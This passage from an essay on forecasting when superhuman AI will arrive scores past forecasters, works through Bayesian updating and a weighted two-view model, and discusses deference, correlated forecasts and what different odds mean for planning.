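| Falls to 2.4-fold a year | 53% |
| Never mattered, only computing power did | 58% |

A fall of a quarter to a half is much smaller than Demski's "plummets" implies. The middle row is the most plausible if researchers need ever more computing power for experiments to keep finding better algorithms. Demski's other reason, that years without success are evidence against present methods, adds to the fall. In the earlier two-hypothesis example, that evidence alone lowered the yearly chance from 16% to about 6%. Halving that to account for slower growth leaves 3%, about a fifth of the original. So the two reasons can produce a steep drop together, but neither does so alone.

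Benson-Tilsen's objection that the drop should be gradual also applies to the money and chips, because nobody knows exactly when their growth will slow. Suppose the yearly chance is 10% before the slowdown and 3% afterwards, and the slowdown is equally likely to begin in any year from 2028 to 2032. The average chance then falls gradually, from 8.6% in 2028 to 5.8% in 2030 and 3% in 2032. So the chance will probably decline around then, as Demski says, but gradually, as Benson-Tilsen says.

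Demski worried in 2025 that investors might lose interest and leave AI companies to rely on their own income. Money may run out later than he feared, because by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning income at a rate of $100 billion a year. The supply of chips now looks like a firmer limit than money.

### Scoring the forecasters

If trends are hard to read, people's records might show whose reading to trust. In October 2026 Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Almost everyone had been too slow:

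| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
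| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better. Todd had given a Millennium problem only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* did unusually well, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted, according to its own authors. If that pace continued, AI would surpass human level between late 2027 and mid-2028 rather than in mid-2027.

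The ratio may not hold, because nearly everything in Todd's comparison is easy to measure. If the argument about benchmarks is right, progress should be fastest in areas like these, which include test scores and revenue. On broader effects, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have changed economic output or employment much.

The questions also overlap. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often picked a number between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, which made him wrong on several questions for the same reason, so his errors are closer to one surprise than to five. That surprise justifies moving forecasts of similar quantities earlier, but it is much weaker evidence that AI researchers were wrong to think superhuman AI needs new ideas.

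The verdict on a forecast also depends on when it is checked. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might have an eight-hour time horizon by then, but it was nowhere near that. Under tdo's post, a commenter called GPT-5's 25-minute 80% horizon strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right about 2025, but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months.

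Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100. The horizon reported in November was a work week, close to the top of her January range and well below her revised guess. Her original range looks more accurate than her revision, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

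### Dates that move back and forth

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In December 2025 it moved its forecast for fully automated coding three to five years later. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was about three years earlier than it had been that summer. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report also moved many other people towards shorter timelines.

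Forecasters are right to change their dates when new evidence arrives, but the size of the changes limits how precise the dates can be. A forecaster who expects their median to move by about three years in the coming year should already give a range wide enough to include those moves. On a bell curve, a standard deviation of three years puts the middle two-thirds of the probability in a six-year range. With that much uncertainty, a median of "early 2028" differs little from one of "late 2029".

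Mathematics also limits how much a well-judged probability should swing. If someone starts at probability *p* and responds correctly to the evidence until the question is settled, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 50%, that is 0.25. If someone goes from 50% to 20%, then to 60% and back to 20%, the squares already total 0.41 before the question is settled. One such case could be bad luck, but a person who does this regularly is overreacting.

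Demski's median depended on whom he had talked to last. Since the world had hardly changed between conversations, most of the shift came from which side's arguments he had heard more recently. His 30% is more useful as the middle of a wide range than as an exact figure.

### Earlier predictions of imminent AI

Over a longer period, people who predicted human-level AI have mostly been too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years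 later, American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists.

Some forecasts of long timelines look bad too. According to Erdil, Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and calculated from their answers that the rest would take a century or more. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil had instead estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer hardware and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Some people dismissed that date as absurd, but that would be harder to do now.

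The older failures don't cancel out the recent successes, because they were mostly forecasts of different things. Todd's forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on existing tests. Minsky and Hinton each saw a machine do something impressive and expected the rest to follow soon, which for Minsky meant the rest of a person's abilities and for Hinton the rest of a radiologist's job. A forecast of superhuman AI within five years requires both that AI improves quickly on tests and that the remaining abilities soon follow, and the optimists' good recent record is almost entirely on tests.

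## How can the two views be weighed in one forecast?

Someone who finds both views partly convincing can estimate the chance of superhuman AI within five years if the existing-ideas argument is right, and again if the missing-theory view is right. They can then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the view they find more likely.

Let *w* be the probability that existing ideas are nearly enough. Suppose that if they are, superhuman AI has a 70% chance of arriving within five years, and that if they aren't, it has a 10% chance. The overall chance is then

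P = 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.6w.

This comes to 22% if *w* is 0.2, 40% if it is 0.5 and 58% if it is 0.8. It reaches 60%, the figure Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticized, when *w* is about 0.83.

The 70% and 10% are only illustrations. The first is below 100% because people who had the right ideas could still run short of chips, money or time. The second is above zero because somebody might find the missing ideas soon enough, and it lies between the 1% and 23% that the Erlang model gave for three missing ideas at different speeds. Other choices change the totals a good deal:

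| Chance if existing ideas are nearly enough | Chance if they aren't | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 | w needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 22% | 40% | 58% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 74% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 5% | 14% | 28% | 41% | Impossible |
| 70% | 1% | 15% | 36% | 56% | 0.86 |
| 70% | 30% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 0.75 |

The input that matters most depends on which view the forecaster favours. At a *w* of 0.2, raising the 10% to 20% adds eight percentage points to the total, while raising the 70% to 80% adds only two. So someone who mostly believes the missing-theory view should think hardest about how quickly people and AI could find the missing ideas.

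With the original inputs, Demski's final estimate of 30% corresponds to a *w* of one third, and his earlier 50% to two thirds. No value of *w* gives Benson-Tilsen's estimate in the comments of around 0.5% to 1% for AGI by 2030, because these inputs give 10% even when *w* is zero. Yet in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he holds only "not super strongly" that people lack the necessary ideas. If his view leaves even a 10% chance that people have those ideas, that case alone adds 7 percentage points to the forecast.

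He can avoid the conflict by rejecting the 70%. To get down to 1%, he would have to give people who already had the ideas at most a 10% chance of building AGI in time. That isn't absurd, since the right ideas could be scattered through the literature without anyone knowing which they are. But Demski expects AI to make it easy to sort through the literature and test combinations. So they may disagree about how quickly people could recognise a sufficient set of ideas, as well as about whether the set exists.

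### Moving the forecast when evidence arrives

To update *w* after a relevant event, a forecaster should estimate how likely the event was under each view. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The forecaster then converts *w* to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

A *w* of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4 that existing ideas suffice. Evidence that is three times as likely if they do as if they don't raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is a *w* of 3/7, or about 0.43. The chance of superhuman AI within five years then rises from 22% to about 36%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 52%. Someone who starts at 0.2 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 20 to reach 60%.

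Anyone who would raise *w* after a success has to lower it after a failure. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of passing some test by a certain date if existing ideas are nearly enough, and a 20% chance otherwise. If *w* starts at 0.2, passing raises it to 0.43 and failing lowers it to 0.11.

The simplest failure is that superhuman AI doesn't arrive. The chance of five years passing without it is 30% if existing ideas are nearly enough and 90% if they aren't, a likelihood ratio of one third. Someone who gave the first view a probability of 0.5 should then lower it to 0.25. If the chances of arrival in the next five years were still 70% and 10% under the two views, their combined forecast would be 25%, down from 40%. The decline would be gradual, as in the earlier two-hypothesis example, but one commenter under the debate had a forecast with two separate peaks, one before 2030 and one later. Benson-Tilsen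 objected that any insight or resource can take longer to produce results than people expect, which would blur the peaks together. He could see a case for separate peaks only if someone had one specific method in mind and nothing similar could work if it failed.

Some evidence should change the other inputs more than *w*. If AI doubles the pace of research, or invents new constructions in mathematics, people may find a missing theory sooner. Raising the 10% to 20% to reflect this takes the total from 22% to 30% without changing *w*. Someone who holds the missing-theory view can therefore stay just as sure of it and still have good reason to shorten their timeline.

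### Why one event can have two ratios

The two sides can agree on everything that happened and still update by different amounts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example. One forecaster thinks AI had a 60% chance of proving something this hard by the end of 2026 if existing ideas are nearly enough, and a 20% chance if a key theory is missing. The first chance is three times the second, so the forecast rises from 22% to 36%. Another forecaster agrees on the 60% but thinks a machine can prove great theorems without being generally intelligent, and so raises the 20% to 50%. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the forecast rises from 22% to 24%. The two forecasters disagree only about how surprising the proof would be if a key theory is missing.

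Benson-Tilsen made this argument in the debate with a drawing of coloured blobs, which showed human knowledge, what language models can do, and the ability to go beyond what people already know. He accepted that what models can do is huge and growing, but thought it was growing by using human knowledge. He would expect more growth of that kind even without the ability to go beyond that knowledge, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. He added that he wasn't sure of this reasoning. Demski drew the models as already reaching slightly beyond human knowledge, and thought that even a little of this might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

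A sceptic who decides after every AI success that it was always going to happen will never update. Believers make the opposite mistake when they assume, without having asked a sceptic beforehand, that each success would have been very unlikely without general intelligence. The best protection is to write down the two probabilities in advance. Ruthenis can fairly use a ratio near one for formal mathematics because he predicted its automation. Wyeth made a commitment in the other direction by saying what would move him to at least 75%. Moving from 25% to 75% on seeing a result implies a ratio of nine.

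### Counting evidence once

AI settled four of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science between September and December 2026. If each result had a ratio of three and a forecaster multiplied the four ratios, the combined ratio would be 81, which would raise *w* from 0.2 to 0.95 and the five-year chance to 67%.

That is far too much, because once AI had solved one such problem, both sides should have expected it to solve more. The forecaster needs to estimate how likely each new result was given the earlier ones. If the first has a ratio of three and each of the others has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about five and the forecast rises to 44%. Evidence of a different kind, such as a model that learns from far less text, would overlap less with the proofs and could justify a larger change than a proof of a fifth famous theorem.

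A report can also repeat evidence that people already had. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's study of Anthropic should have made much of that change months earlier. He asked whether they had needed METR's word before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace, and what they had expected such a report to find. METR mainly added an outside check, so forecasters who had believed Anthropic's August statement about its pace should have moved only a little in November, while those who had dismissed it as marketing had good reason to move further.

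### What other people's forecasts add

Few people can study semiconductor supply, the history of science and the inside of an AI company, so nearly everyone's timeline depends partly on somebody else's. Rice suggests in *Epistemic deference* that deferring to an expert makes sense only for someone who doesn't know the full case for and against the expert's position. Once you know the expert's arguments and can judge them, the expert's confidence adds little. Few people can judge all the arguments about AI timelines, and outsiders can't because METR has unpublished evidence.

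Rice also distinguishes deferring to one chosen person from averaging the views of many. The plain average of Demski's 30% and Benson-Tilsen's 1% is 15.5%, the same result as the calculation with *w* when each man is equally likely to be right. Some forecasters instead multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives a probability of 6%. This method gives much more weight to an estimate close to zero, so it is a poor choice if the person who made that estimate may be overconfident.

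Agreement among forecasters is less informative when they share sources. Suppose Alice has seen evidence with a ratio of three. She tells Bob and Carol, who adopt her view, and all three then tell you that superhuman AI is coming soon. If you treat their views as independent, you will use a ratio of 27 instead of three. Starting from a *w* of 0.2, your forecast will be 62% instead of 36%. Repetition alone can therefore produce the confidence that Benson-Tilsen objects to.

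Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this. If every two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. For example, METR's report was the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind, so a reader should count METR's evidence once, then ask what each forecaster adds to it.

In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen warns that when many people in a group defer to others, the group will count the same evidence two, three or four times and its members will all make the same mistakes. They will also struggle to update correctly, because they have copied a conclusion without the details that led to it. He applies this to timelines in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). He writes that most of the money and effort for reducing AI risk is allocated on the assumption that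 AGI will arrive within a decade, and that this consensus is both somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seems. He would like people who defer to name the person they are deferring to, so that he can criticize that person's argument instead of "taking potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

Benson-Tilsen includes himself in the criticism. When people asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long explanation. He now wishes he had said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on it. In the comments, Wei Dai, who had criticized Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, questioned whether people making a career of AI safety should have deferred at all, when they could have examined the strategy themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but that nobody can investigate every important question first.

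His *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) suggests that people who adjust a probability because of what others think should also share the unadjusted one. Greenblatt does something close to this. He usually publishes a number near his own view, to avoid starting a chain of people who defer to each other, and says that taking other experts into account would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander includes other people's views in his forecast and says so. He gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He leaves part of the remaining 25% because some smart people think AI will develop like an ordinary technology, so a reader who averaged his forecast with theirs would count their view twice.

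Sceptics share sources too. Academics who doubt language models read the same critics and go to the same conferences, so a large majority in a survey may reflect only a few independent judgements. Benson-Tilsen was puzzled by how many different reasons people gave him for expecting AGI soon. He considered four explanations: there might really be that many good reasons, the reasons might all depend on one assumption he hadn't understood, he might have met an unusual group, or people might have found their reasons after reaching the conclusion. A long list of reasons is strong evidence only if the first explanation is right.

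### Does ignorance imply a long wait?

Benson-Tilsen treats "smeared out" timelines as "long" ones, but a distribution can be smeared out without being long. Suppose someone knows only that superhuman AI will take between one and a hundred years. If they spread their probability evenly over the years, the next five get about 4% and the median wait is 50 years. If they spread it evenly over the logarithm of the wait, so that one to ten years is as likely as ten to a hundred, the next five years get 35% and the median is ten years. Both are reasonable ways to represent their ignorance, and both leave a real chance of a very long wait.

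The second is more natural for someone who knows roughly how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, but not how much further it has to go, and who therefore can't rule out that it will get there very soon.

Ignorance alone can't justify a 60% chance within five years or Benson-Tilsen's own 1%. His timeline is long because of the missing-theory view, and ignorance only widens the range of dates.

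Benson-Tilsen would answer that his starting point, that steel never arranges itself into a bridge, already favours a long wait. Demski replied in the comments that such a starting point makes nearly everything in the modern world look wildly improbable. Before using it, a forecaster would have to update it on the fact that we live on a planet with intelligent life, a few centuries after the industrial revolution and several decades into the age of computers. Nobody knows how to do that calculation for superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen clarified that he meant people who lack the necessary understanding, not loose steel. That is fair, but the starting point then depends on how much people already understand, which *w* measures.

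Forecasters on both sides tend to spread their probability over a wider range of dates than their reputations suggest. Before the changes of November 2026, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years.

### What different odds change in practice

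In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's distribution to argue that people should plan for the whole range of dates. The distribution gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By those figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord's own distribution is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little attention to slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students.

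His example is a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving first, so even if the book would then be worthless, it keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same calculation, a five-year project has to be about 1.3 times as valuable as a quick one to be the better choice if the chance of transformative AI within five years is 22%, and 2.5 times as valuable if the chance is 60%. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, and in those cases either forecast leads to the same decision.

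Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines, because their work can do more good if AI comes early. In that case, fewer people will have had time to work on the problems, the danger will be greater, and planning will be easier because the world will be more like the present one. He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. If an hour of work does three times as much good when AI comes early, preparing for an early arrival is the better use of that hour whenever the probability of one is above 25%. Someone who puts that probability at 22% and someone who puts it at 36% would then choose differently, although neither thinks an early arrival is likely.

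He has also argued that people spend too much effort on exact dates. He thinks a median of six years rather than fifteen makes little difference to most plans, but a 50% rather than a 20% chance of fully automated AI research within three years should make a substantial difference.

Benson-Tilsen's essay raises a problem that would remain even if everyone had the right forecast. Imagine ten funders with $10 million each, who all correctly believe that the best overall split is $80 million for projects that help within ten years and $20 million for slower ones. If each funder supports only the projects at the top of the list, the fast ones get all $100 million. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, so funders see no good ones to support. Benson-Tilsen's example of a neglected slow project is enhancing human intelligence, so that later generations would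 be better able to make AI safe. Funders can address the problem by checking what the others already fund, even if they disagree about timelines.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan should allow for something decisive happening in 2027 and still work if nothing does. The exchange around *Enough about AI timelines* includes a warning against using dates to persuade people at all, because dates create panic and lead listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

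Some decisions stay the same across a wide range of probabilities. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage, it is worth taking whenever the chance of needing it is above 2%. Benson-Tilsen thinks even a probability of 0.1% justifies banning AGI research, because everyone could die. Demski, whose estimate was at least 30 times Benson-Tilsen's, also called for a halt at the end of the debate. Kokotajlo and Erdil gave very different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 but agreed that people should prepare for one.
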